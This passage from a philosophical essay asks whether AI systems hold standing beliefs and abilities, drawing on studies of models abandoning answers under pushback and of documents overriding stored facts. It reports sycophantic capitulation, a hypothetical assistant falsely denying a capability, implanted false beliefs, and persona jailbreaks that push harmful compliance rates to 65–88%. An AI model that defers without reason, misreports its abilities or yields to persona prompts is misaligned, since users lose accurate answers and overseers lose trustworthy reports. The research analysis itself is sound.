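The model was right 66% of the time at first, so the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. A model that corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the same rates, but started above 76%, would have lost accuracy. When Lee cut replies off at 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell slightly. The short limit mainly prevented the model from finding its mistakes.

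In other experiments, challenges mostly did damage. The two models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) dropped right answers 41.8% and 43.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that challenges without content led models to drop right answers but not to correct wrong ones. How much room the models had to reason may explain part of the disagreement between experiments, though the models and the wording of the challenges differed too.

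Apologies don't reliably show that a model has given up its answer. OLMo 2, one of Lee's models, opened 80% of its full-length replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. High confidence also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer. Even with room to reason, Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%.

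Huang and Zhang tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, comparing each challenged conversation with an otherwise identical one without the challenge. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved more under the mild dispute (21.7 points) than under the opinion (13.1). Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other, so a single figure for how well a model keeps its answers can't show how it responds to each kind.

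An AI system may give the same answer repeatedly and still abandon it when a user disagrees. Claude Sonnet 5 said all 21 times that it was acceptable to clean an open wound by pouring water on it. After the user disagreed in one sentence, it said this was wrong. Moral questions like these have no agreed answer key, but the user had given it no reason to change its answer.

The clearest contrast came from arithmetic puzzles, where Huang and Zhang knew the right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly redid the sum under pressure. It showed its working in 15% of its replies when unchallenged and in 70–91% under most of the polite challenges, and at least 84% of those reworked replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often switched answers without showing any new working, and when the user stated a contrary opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Both models changed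 their answers under pressure, but Sonnet's changes fit a system that treats truth as the standard for its answers, while Haiku's look more like deference.

### When a document contradicts the weights

A document in the prompt can also conflict with what a model has stored, without anyone arguing, and how often the model keeps its stored answer depends heavily on the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two experiments. In a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their stored answer in 47% of cases after the researchers swapped a name in a passage. In a 2024 experiment by Xie and colleagues, models followed fluent, coherent counter-evidence 96% of the time. In another experiment, models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on their stored answers less than 3.6% of the time.

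A system that follows a document over a stored fact may still have endorsed that fact. If the assistant has stored that a museum is on 53rd Street and a recent notice gives a new address, it should use the new address. But models can defer to the prompt when they shouldn't. *Three Regimes* also cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for stored knowledge and 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge.

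To say how far a model should defer, we need to know how sure it was and how reliable the source is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, controlled both. Their main model, Gemma 3, chose between two latitudes for a city and then received advice from an imaginary second model of stated accuracy. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By the rules of probability, its confidence should fall to

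$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%,$$

so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as this rule allows. Supporting advice moved it about as far as it should. The model had a sensible degree of confidence to begin with but gave it too little weight against contrary advice.

Sometimes a model has no single stored belief about a fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt from conflicts within its memory, which show up as different answers to different wordings of a question. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) predicts conflicts within memory for facts that change over time or that people dispute, because the training text contains several versions. A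 document may then affect which of two stored answers the model gives without overturning anything the model had settled on.

### Does reflection add anything?

For people, approval on reflection is often the most demanding of the four, but the evidence for models is mixed. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false physics used the wrong law of gravity to solve problems, but identified the law as false when they asked it to critique a text containing it. Using the law while rejecting it on reflection counts against a settled belief in it.

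Most of the more plausible claims survived. The team implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens made little difference. In one case the model noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes, weighed the two temperatures and settled on 450°F. (The conclusion is false, but people reflect their way to false beliefs too.)

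However, the team also found that once a model had taken a position early in its reasoning, it seldom reversed it. If a claim survives a long reflection, that may show only that the model started from it. A tester can learn more by varying the quality of the reasons. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 either a correct step-by-step solution to an arithmetic puzzle or one with a planted error, as if the model had written it, and then disputed the answer in two ways. The model gave up the correct solution in 6% and 4% of its replies, respectively, and corrected the faulty one in 57% and 38%, so it was clearly checking the steps. But it abandoned the wrong answer less readily when the faulty solution accompanied it than when the answer appeared alone. The results were less clear on new puzzles.

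Together, these experiments favour a combined test. If the system relies on an item in unrelated tasks, the item guides its behaviour. Challenging the item with objections of varying quality shows whether the system is merely supposing it. Given both kinds of evidence, the system's assent adds little, and its reflection is informative mainly when it has a fair chance to reject the item.

### Did the system ever accept what it stores?

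Otto's notebook held only what he had once consciously accepted. Pretraining, by contrast, adjusts a model's weights to fit a sentence without the network considering the sentence and agreeing to it, and the network can't decline to learn it.

Training might still favour claims from trustworthy sources, which would loosely resemble acceptance. Slocum and colleagues tested this by rewriting their invented documents to cite respected institutions, invented ones or none. The change made no clear difference to whether the model took up the claim. Repeating the claim plainly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered more. False claims that the original model found less probable were harder to implant. On most tests, this prior probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well training implanted a claim. This resembles a filter, but it depends on how well a claim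 fits what the model has already learned and involves no act of acceptance.

A system's earlier statements are a closer counterpart to past endorsement. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. To test whether it was just copying, they asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time, so its answers still depended on the question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Models give extra weight to a claim they have already made, though having made it is no evidence that it is true.

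An agent's notes to itself combine both features. When an agent writes "user is allergic to tree nuts" in its memory file, it has accepted what the user said, much as Otto accepted the address. But a note may also record something the agent never accepted ("user thinks Bell Rock dates from 1844; check"), and some scaffolds write summaries automatically, without giving the model a chance to object. In a later conversation, the model has the note's text but no memory of writing it. A tester could give an agent the same note labelled as its own, the user's or a stranger's, and compare how often the agent relied on it under each label. If agents favour their own notes as they favour their own answers, an early mistake could become harder to correct simply because the agent wrote it down.

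Asking the model whether it meant what it wrote doesn't settle the matter either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted an unrelated word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. If the researchers had also added the concept behind the word to the model's earlier activations, it more often claimed the word as its own, sometimes with an invented explanation. The model seems to consult some trace of what it was about to say, not only reread the text. But someone who can alter that trace can make the model report, with apparent sincerity, an endorsement that never happened.

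### Does a refused skill fail the test?

Endorsing a skill could mean being willing to use it, since a skill is not something that can be accepted as true or rejected as false. The assistant that declines to write a break-in program fails that test, and would fail it more clearly if it kept refusing under pressure and gave good reasons when asked to reflect.

But the refusal doesn't show that the assistant lacks the skill, any more than Dotto's distrust of his memory for names shows that he can't remember them. If ability required willingness, training a model to refuse would remove its dangerous skills by definition, and anyone who got around the refusals would seem to have created those skills from nothing.

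An AI system can also endorse the information behind a skill it refuses to use, because the refusal concerns only one use of that information. Suppose an assistant that refuses to write a break-in program is asked to review a company's server. It might point out the weakness that such a program would exploit and recommend a repair that makes sense only if the weakness is real. It would then be relying on what it has stored about the weakness. If it also kept to its finding when the company's engineer objected without giving a reason, it would have a good claim to believe that information.

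A different kind of refusal does bear on belief. Suppose the assistant declines to multiply two eight-digit numbers without the tool, saying it would probably get them wrong. If it also ignores such products when they appear in its own earlier working, and recalculates them with the tool, it doesn't endorse the *results* of its skill. It might be underestimating its accuracy, like Doubting Dan with his nonsense syllables. If a tester got it to try anyway and found that nine answers in ten were right, the assistant would have a reliable ability whose results it didn't believe.

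## Whose disposition is it: the network's, the character's or the conversation's?

Developers often run several products on one network, and a stored fact may shape nearly every relevant reply in one product and almost none in another. Suppose a company uses the same weights for a science tutor and a travel booking agent. They differ only in their system prompts, the instructions a developer places at the start of every conversation. The company instructs the tutor to explain things patiently and the agent to discuss only bookings. The weights store the fact that the sea covers the road to a certain island at high tide. The tutor mentions this whenever it is relevant to a lesson on tides, but the booking agent will book a taxi along that road at high tide without mentioning it.

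The tests of typical use, availability and endorsement then give different results for the two products. (The figures are invented.)

| | Tutor | Booking agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact unasked when it matters | 90% | 2% | 11% |
| States the fact when someone asks | 98% | 4% | 13% |
| Keeps to the fact when someone denies it | 95% | 5% | 14% |

The agent's 4% is poor evidence of ignorance, because the agent was instructed to keep to bookings. But those instructions don't require it to book a taxi for a time when the sea covers the road, or to agree with a traveller who says that the road never floods.

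The last column assumes that nine in ten of the relevant conversations are with the booking agent. The network's overall rate of use is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 11%. If the company closed its booking service, this rate would rise to 90% with no change to the network's weights. An average over everything a network does can therefore reflect its customers more than the network itself. Before we can say whether the fact is a standing belief, we have to say whose belief it would be. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the main candidates.

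### The network

Abilities most naturally belong to the trained network. It lasts from one conversation to the next, and whatever the tutor or the booking agent can do without tools depends on the network's weights.

Gaps in knowledge often belong to the network too. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a network to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. Marks et al. suggest that models have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry" because the network itself didn't know the answer. An author can't write a character who reliably states a fact the author doesn't know, so a gap in the network's knowledge limits all of its characters. Some characters may still lack knowledge that the network has.

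Some people also attribute goals to the network itself, behind whatever character it presents. The best evidence for this in *The Persona Selection Model* is an experiment in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 what a coin toss will decide. Heads means a probability puzzle, and tails means a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The text breaks off just before the result, and the model has to complete the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect appeared across many variants, but not in the network before post-training. The assistant's preferences had affected words that weren't the assistant's. The network may have preferences of its own, or training on the assistant's lines may only have changed how it writes the rest of the text.

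Beliefs and desires are much harder to attribute to the network than abilities are. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the network as the thing we talk to partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its character fits. For example, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model produced several lines of settings for a programming notebook, presumably because the words looked like part of such a file.

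### The running instance

A network does nothing until a computer runs it, so the disposition might belong to what philosophers call a virtual instance, which is the network as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computing takes place. The virtual instance is a better candidate than the machine, because one conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may work on many conversations at once.

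The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing lasting is there. In his view, only the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that is too little to make a persisting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also keeps intermediate results for every earlier token and uses them as it writes. In a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the computation at token 101 draws on 100 earlier positions, through 8 components in each of 80 layers. That makes

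$$8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000$$

connections, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of what they carry resembles an intention. When Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a line ending in "starving rabbit". Researchers found that a signal for "rabbit" was active before it had written the first word of that line.

This argument has the awkward consequence that a conversation has two subjects, one after the other, if a product changes models partway through, perhaps because a question looks difficult. The new model can't use the old one's intermediate results, so it has to compute its own from the transcript. If the change came after the words "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin accept that there are two subjects even if the user notices nothing.

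### The conversation and its memory

Chalmers avoids this consequence by identifying the things we talk to with threads. A thread is a series of instances, each taking over the conversation's record from the one before, so a thread can survive a change of model. He draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which an operation separates office workers' memories of work from their memories of home. Each worker's body then supports two streams of memory, much as one network supports many threads.

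It makes sense to treat the thread as the holder of information that users give a system. Suppose a traveller tells a booking agent that she can't climb stairs, and the company switches models before she asks for a hotel. If the agent then requests a ground-floor room, it is natural to say that it remembered. The information guided its behaviour, and the thread is what connects her remark to the booking.

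Skills are harder to attribute to a thread. If a thread switches from a model that can multiply eight-digit numbers to one that can't, it loses that ability even though its record stays the same.

The record may also be unreliable. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that an agent's apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, summarises or adds earlier text, and that small changes to this text can have large effects. They conclude that developers should measure how well an agent keeps its identity before, during and after its use, rather than assume that it does. If the scaffold shortens the traveller's conversation and drops her remark about stairs, the thread loses the belief. People forget things too, so this isn't a decisive objection to threads, but it means that whoever writes the summaries partly decides what the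 thread believes.

### The character as a real pattern

Users mostly predict what a tutor will say by thinking about the tutor, not about servers or transcripts. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that this gives us a reason to think that characters exist. They follow Daniel Dennett, who held that a pattern is real if it lets us describe something more efficiently than by listing every detail. We can predict the tutor's next reply fairly well by supposing that it wants the student to understand tides and thinks she has confused them with waves, whereas nobody could predict the reply by working through billions of weights.

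If predictive success were enough to establish that something has a mind, we would count too many minds. Keeling and Street imagine a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire for order at court. But he can predict it equally well from Roberta's ideas about the queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going, which also explain what happens when she steps out of her role. Attributing minds only to the two players explains the game better than attributing minds to their characters as well, so the queen doesn't have a mind of her own.

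They think a chatbot differs from the queen because there is no Roberta behind it. Outside conversations, the network produces things like notebook settings, which suggests that it has no coherent psychology. The user also doesn't invent the character, unlike the castaway in the film *Cast Away*, who makes up a personality for a volleyball called Wilson. Two users who disagree about the tutor can predict whether it will refuse a request and then find out who was right, whereas nothing could settle a disagreement about what Wilson thinks. The argument would be weaker if results like the coin toss turned out to reflect stable aims in the network, since the network might then be to the character what Roberta is to the queen.

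Some characters are too thin to help explain a model's replies. If a user writes "You are a pirate" and the model adds some pirate slang, the instruction already explains the replies, and citing a pirate's beliefs and desires would add nothing. The booking agent may be nearly as thin.

Standing dispositions pose a more serious problem for this view. They persist when nothing triggers them, as a glass stays fragile while it sits in a cabinet. But Keeling and Street hold that a character in the weights is "merely potential" until some conversation brings it out, so when nobody is using the tutor, there would be no tutor to believe anything about tides. They could answer that the network has a standing disposition to produce a tutor with those beliefs, but that disposition would belong to the network rather than the tutor.

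Beckmann and Butlin describe a view on which the tutor continues to exist overnight. A mind, on this view, consists of the mechanisms in a network that produce behaviour while a particular persona is active, so every conversation with that persona involves the same mind. But if two users talk to the persona simultaneously, and one says that an election has taken place while the other says it was cancelled, a single mind seems to believe both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would have branches with different experiences, and that this is no stranger than one person believing different things at different times. Their reply makes the view consistent, but anyone predicting the persona's answer about the election would still need to know which conversation it was in.

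### How stable is the assistant character?

If we attribute beliefs to a character, it matters how long the character lasts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each model's activations in each role. In all three models, the roles differed most in how much they resembled the default assistant. Evaluators and consultants were near the assistant end of this scale, and bards and ghosts were near the other end.

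The team then tracked the models' positions on the scale in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The models stayed near the assistant while helping with code or writing. They drifted well away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, though nobody had asked them to play a role. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So a model's position depended much more on what the user had just said than on its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant.

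The earlier conversation still has some influence, as Beckmann and Butlin found in an experiment with one of these models, Qwen 3. They started from a conversation in which the model had come to present itself as a conscious being. They shifted the intermediate results stored for the model's own past replies towards the assistant's end of the scale, then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original stored results, and a language model every time with the shifted ones. The weights and the text were the same in both cases, so the character must have been partly stored in the running instance. Beckmann and Butlin tested only one conversation with one model, and they call the results preliminary.

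### Does a new character bring new knowledge or skills?

Changing the character can have a huge effect on what a model is willing to do. Lu and colleagues asked their models harmful questions directly and got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When the prompt first gave the model a persona likely to comply, such as an extremist, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. The weights were the same throughout, so whatever ability these answers required was already in the network. (A judging program rated the answers for harm, which doesn't show that the advice would have worked.)

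They also tried to hold the character in place. If *h* stands for the activations in one layer, *v* for the direction of the scale (with length 1) and τ for the lowest position allowed, the adjustment is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where ⟨*h*,*v*⟩ is the model's current position. At position 3 with a minimum of 5, the adjustment moves the model up by 2, and at position 6 it does nothing. Applied to several layers at once, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The assistant's ordinary skills evidently don't depend on its being free to become someone else. But the result doesn't tell us whether a model playing a demon is as good at mathematics as the assistant, because the adjustment only ever moved models towards the assistant.

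A model's knowledge seems to change less than its willingness, at least when it is only playing a part. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) got models to speak as historical figures by prompting them, giving them examples or training them further. The models played the figures convincingly, but probing showed no substantial change in which statements they internally represented as true or false. A model playing Charles Darwin might therefore defend his mistaken theory of heredity while still representing it as false.

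The marking changed more in models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Long conversations can change it too. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a claim marked as factual at the start could be marked as non-factual by the end, or vice versa. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while generic information mostly kept its marking. It seems reasonable to attribute the stable markings to the network and the changeable ones to the character or the conversation.

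Preferences show a similar mixture of shared and separate parts. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in a model's activations that tracked which tasks the assistant preferred. Pushing the activations along this direction raised the chance that the model chose a given task from about 5% to about 95%, on average across six personas. But the personas don't share the assistant's preferences. Beckmann and Butlin describe the same direction as responding weakly to writing a phishing email when the assistant is active and strongly when an evil persona is. The network seems to supply one mechanism for preferring things, and the persona determines what the model prefers.

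### When only another character shows the skill

Suppose the assistant refuses to write a break-in program but writes a working one when a user tells it to play a criminal hacker. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the network can write such programs. Whether the *assistant* can write them depends on whether it is playing the hacker or the hacker has replaced it.

To judge whether the assistant is only playing the hacker, we can look at behaviour that has nothing to do with hacking. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which the helpful assistant still refused harmful requests while playing the villain Voldemort, whereas a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not refuse them. If the model drops the hacker's voice as soon as the user mentions a medical emergency, and gives its usual careful advice, the assistant was probably still present and wrote the program while playing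 the hacker. In that case the skill is also the assistant's, and its refusals are less firm than they looked. If the model goes on lying and threatening whatever the subject, it makes more sense to attribute the program to the network and the hacker.

### When a belief lasts for one conversation

The traveller's remark about stairs shows that a standing belief can be confined to one thread. If she stops writing for eight hours, nothing is computed for her in that time, but the record remains and would guide the next reply, so the belief persists as a person's beliefs do during sleep. In a new conversation without a memory file, the agent lacks the belief because that thread never contained the information, so it hasn't forgotten anything.

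Testers who pool the network's answers from many separate conversations may wrongly conclude that it contradicts itself about the election, even though each thread is consistent. They need to return to the subject later in the same thread, in different words, to find out whether that thread holds a belief. Testing whether the network holds it requires fresh conversations in which nobody has supplied the answer.

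### When the developer changes the system prompt

A system prompt that says "answer in under fifty words" changes only the tutor's circumstances, just as a noisy room changes a teacher's. Replacing the tutor's whole prompt with the booking agent's need not create a new subject either. A science teacher who works in a travel agency on Saturdays still knows about tides, even if her employer has told her to stick to hotels. Keeling and Street's reasoning about the queen and the bard implies that we should prefer one assistant with two jobs to two separate characters if both hypotheses predict the replies equally well.

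Some evidence favours the view that a single assistant persists across roles. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they also pushed its activations away from the assistant, it replied that it was born in São Paulo. The assistant kept its identity when the prompt alone gave it a new job, and adding the push produced something much closer to a new character.

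The company could run a similar check on its booking agent by looking at traits that neither prompt mentions. Suppose a traveller writes that her taxi has stopped on the island road and water is coming in. If the agent drops the booking, explains that the tide is rising and tells her to get to higher ground and call for help, then a single assistant had the knowledge and failed to use it when booking taxis. If the agent offers her a later taxi, the company should not count on the tutor's knowledge to protect its travellers, even if the weights contain it.

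## What should be said when the tests disagree?

Suppose the travel company rewrites its booking agent's instructions. The agent now tells any traveller who asks that the sea covers the island road at high tide, but it still books taxis to use that road at high tide. We know which system we are asking about, yet it passes the test of availability and fails the test of typical use.

The tests can conflict in at least three ways. In this table, a system endorses an item if it agrees with the item when someone presents it.

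| Conflict | Case | Typical use | Availability | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can state it, seldom uses it | An assistant names the user's nut allergy whenever she asks, then suggests macarons | fails | passes | passes |
| Uses it, disowns it | An assistant that sorts job applications marks people down for career breaks, but says that breaks don't matter | passes | passes | fails |
| Recognises it, never recalls it | A model picks Skerryvore from a list of lighthouses but never names it unaided | fails | fails | passes |

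People show similar conflicts. Many who know that Noah built the Ark will answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses this illusion. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine when it refers to a man. Schwitzgebel himself recognises the surnames of many college acquaintances but can't recall them unprompted.

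### Could one test decide?

We could avoid these conflicts by using only one test. If that test were typical use, only the assistant that sorts applications would have the belief in question. If it were availability, the assistant that knows about the allergy would have it too. If it were endorsement, only the allergy assistant and the model that recognises Skerryvore would.

Each test has awkward consequences. A strict test of use implies that someone who answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark doesn't believe that Noah built the Ark. A test of assent looks more promising, but Schwitzgebel points out that people sometimes sincerely assent to sentences they don't really understand, or assent because they are deceiving themselves.

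A particular experiment can reasonably use a tidier definition than ordinary language provides. Calderon and colleagues had to define knowing a fact before they could count the facts that a model knew. But we can't infer from this definition that a model will use those facts when nobody asks for them.

Letting a single failure decide is also risky. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a failed task counts against an ability only if lacking that ability best explains the failure. A model that miscounts the letter R in "strawberry" may be able to count but have received the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters.

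Others would look for what causes the behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Against dispositionalism*, hold that beliefs are relations to structured representations in the mind, and that the laws by which beliefs are acquired, stored and changed determine those relations. If so, a list of dispositions leaves out what explains them. By studying those representations, we might find out why the sorting assistant marks people down for career breaks but denies that breaks matter.

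Schwitzgebel replies in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that an account tied to human architecture would deny beliefs to an alien or a machine merely because it worked differently inside, even if it acted and reacted just as a believer does. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in the brain makes a person extraverted, but being extraverted is a matter of how she tends to act and react, whatever the cause.

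The comparison is persuasive as an account of what we *mean* by belief, but the mechanism still matters for predicting what a network will do after someone edits its weights. The two sides may also be discussing different things. *How Beliefs Are Like Colors* distinguishes the beliefs people attribute to one another in ordinary life from the states some cognitive scientists posit to explain behaviour.

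### Are there any standing beliefs?

A more radical answer is that none of the systems in the table has a standing belief, because the mind contains no such things. Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, arrives at this view by way of Otto's notebook. Three claims about the case are each attractive but hard to hold together:

1. Standing beliefs are part of the mind.
2. Otto's notebook plays a role relevantly like that of Inga's memory.
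3. Otto's mind doesn't extend into his notebook.

Clark and Chalmers reject the third claim, while Adams and Aizawa reject the second. Gertler largely accepts Clark and Chalmers's comparison between notebook and memory, but rejects the first claim because she finds the consequences of an extended mind worrying. On her view, the mind consists only of occurrent attitudes and experiences.

Gertler's view implies that Inga's mind contains no belief about the museum while she is thinking about something else. Most of us would say that Inga knows where the museum is even when she is asleep, and that a stranger asleep next door doesn't. This difference helps to explain where each of them will walk tomorrow. Gertler's view can still account for it, because Inga is disposed to walk to 53rd Street and the stranger isn't. The view denies only that this disposition is part of Inga's mind.

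If that reply works, little changes for someone studying an AI system. A traveller still needs to know whether the stored fact about the tide will affect her booking, and the answer doesn't depend on whether we call that stored fact a belief. The conflicts in the table would remain, as conflicts among dispositions. The argument doesn't threaten standing abilities either, since a sleeping Portuguese speaker still has the ability to speak Portuguese, even if that ability isn't part of her mind.

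### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel accepts that people have standing beliefs but thinks some questions about them have no yes-or-no answer. His example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies it. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back.

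Schwitzgebel holds that while Geraldine is working on a client's account and not thinking about her son, she is in between believing that her son smokes and not believing it. As in his example of the half-forgotten telephone number, he sees no further fact about what she *really* believes.

Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, extends this to someone who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they weren't. Her judgment when she speaks differs from her dispositional belief, which is somewhere between believing and not believing that they are equal. The sorting assistant resembles her, so reporting only what it says about career breaks, or only how it ranks the applicants, would be misleading.

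Before calling a case in between, we should check whether the system has an excuse, as Joe did when he kept quiet about his beer. Schwitzgebel considers the rule of thumb that an excused failure occurs only in a narrow range of circumstances. If an assistant omits the nut allergy only when its instructions limit it to five words, the omission hardly counts. If it also leaves the allergy out of shopping lists and restaurant bookings, the failure is much harder to excuse. Schwitzgebel doubts that any exact rule could separate excused failures from the rest, but testers can at least find out how wide a range of circumstances a failure occurs in.

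An answer of "in between" isn't an evasion, because it can help people who have to make decisions. The travel company has to decide whether to trust its agent with the island road, and it can decide more sensibly if it knows that the agent states that the road floods but doesn't apply that fact. It could, for example, have its software check the tide before confirming any taxi. Being told that the agent "really" believes the road floods wouldn't help the company choose.

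Schwitzgebel's own explanation of why belief is a useful concept raises a more serious worry. People who have some of the dispositions that go with a belief usually have many of the others, so we can predict much from little evidence. He admits that these patterns would have little purpose if cases like Ellen's and Geraldine's were the norm.

Such cases may be much closer to the norm for AI systems. The memory systems that Li and colleagues tested stated most personal facts when asked but seldom applied them to indirect requests, though the researchers had chosen difficult ones. If we can infer so little about a system's other behaviour from its correct answers, "it believes this" is a poor summary, even when a full description would be accurate.

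People will probably use the word "belief" even when the tests disagree. In *Superficialism About Belief*, Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*" for an AI system that has the right dispositions, leaving open whether it is conscious, and he expects people to drop the asterisk when they speak. Dropping it would be fairly harmless for predicting behaviour if the system's dispositions went together as they do in people, but where they don't, users will expect too much of the system.

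### Would a number be better?

A degree of confidence is the wrong measure of where the cases in the table fall between yes and no. Someone who is 60% sure of rain will tend to hedge whenever the subject comes up, whereas Ellen is sure of her rule when asked about it and then breaks it without hesitation in conversation.

An average can hide the same difference in a model. Suppose one model names the right lighthouse half the time, however anyone asks. Another always gets direct questions right and reversed questions wrong. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each model scores 50%. A user who asks only direct questions will get a right answer every time from the second model and half the time from the first.

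We might instead measure how closely a system matches the whole pattern for a belief. Schwitzgebel says that attributing a belief becomes more appropriate as someone has more of the dispositions in the pattern, and more of the central ones. A simple version of such a score is

$$M = w_U U + w_A A + w_E E,$$

where *U*, *A* and *E* are the rates of use, availability and endorsement, and the weights *w* add up to 1. (This formula and the figures below are only an illustration, and aren't Schwitzgebel's.)

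| System | Use | Availability | Endorsement | Equal weights | 60% of the weight on use, 20% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that knows the allergy | 10% | 98% | 95% | 68% | 45% |
| Assistant that sorts applications | 90% | 95% | 5% | 63% | 74% |

If the tests are weighted equally, the first assistant seems to believe what it stores slightly more than the second does. If use counts for more, the first seems to believe it much less than the second does, even though neither assistant has changed.

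Someone who favours degrees can reply that each rate is still a good measure on its own. It is useful to know that an assistant takes the allergy into account in 10% of the relevant conversations, or that it multiplies correctly in 60% of its attempts. But to combine the rates, we need a reason to prefer one set of weights. The most obvious basis for choosing the weights is what we want to know.

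### What does the person asking want to know?

Schwitzgebel imagines a child revising for a test. She remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We may well say she believes the Pilgrims landed there in 1620 if we want to predict her marks in a quiz on dates, but we would hesitate to say so if we want to know whether she understands that Europeans landed there.

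People ask about AI systems for different reasons too. Suppose the imagined assistant writes a working break-in program in response to one plain request in 10,000. A skilled tester who spends a week refining the prompt gets a working program in 40% of attempts. When a user asks whether it can write such programs, the assistant says it can't.

Someone assessing hazards should ask what an attacker could get from the assistant with a realistic amount of effort. If attackers could do what the tester did, they could get a working program in 40% of attempts, even though the assistant usually refuses. The assessment should allow for attackers who have months to try and need only one prompt that works.

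Someone predicting ordinary conduct should use the rate for plain requests. At one in 10,000, a million such requests would produce about 100 working programs. Using the tester's 40% rate would give an estimate of 400,000, which is far too high because few users will spend a week on a prompt.

Neither rate shows whether the assistant was lying when it denied having the ability. To judge its honesty, we have to find out whether it treats the denial as true. If it plans a security exercise in which it will write such programs itself, and it relies on being able to finish them, it is relying on an ability it denies having, which is some evidence of dishonesty. If it always assigns that work to someone else because it expects to fail, its denial is more likely a mistake.

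The same approach works for beliefs. Someone worried about a leak of medical information wants to know whether any prompt would get the assistant to reveal the user's nut allergy, while someone asking it to plan dinner wants to know whether it will leave out nuts.

### How regulators and developers divide the question

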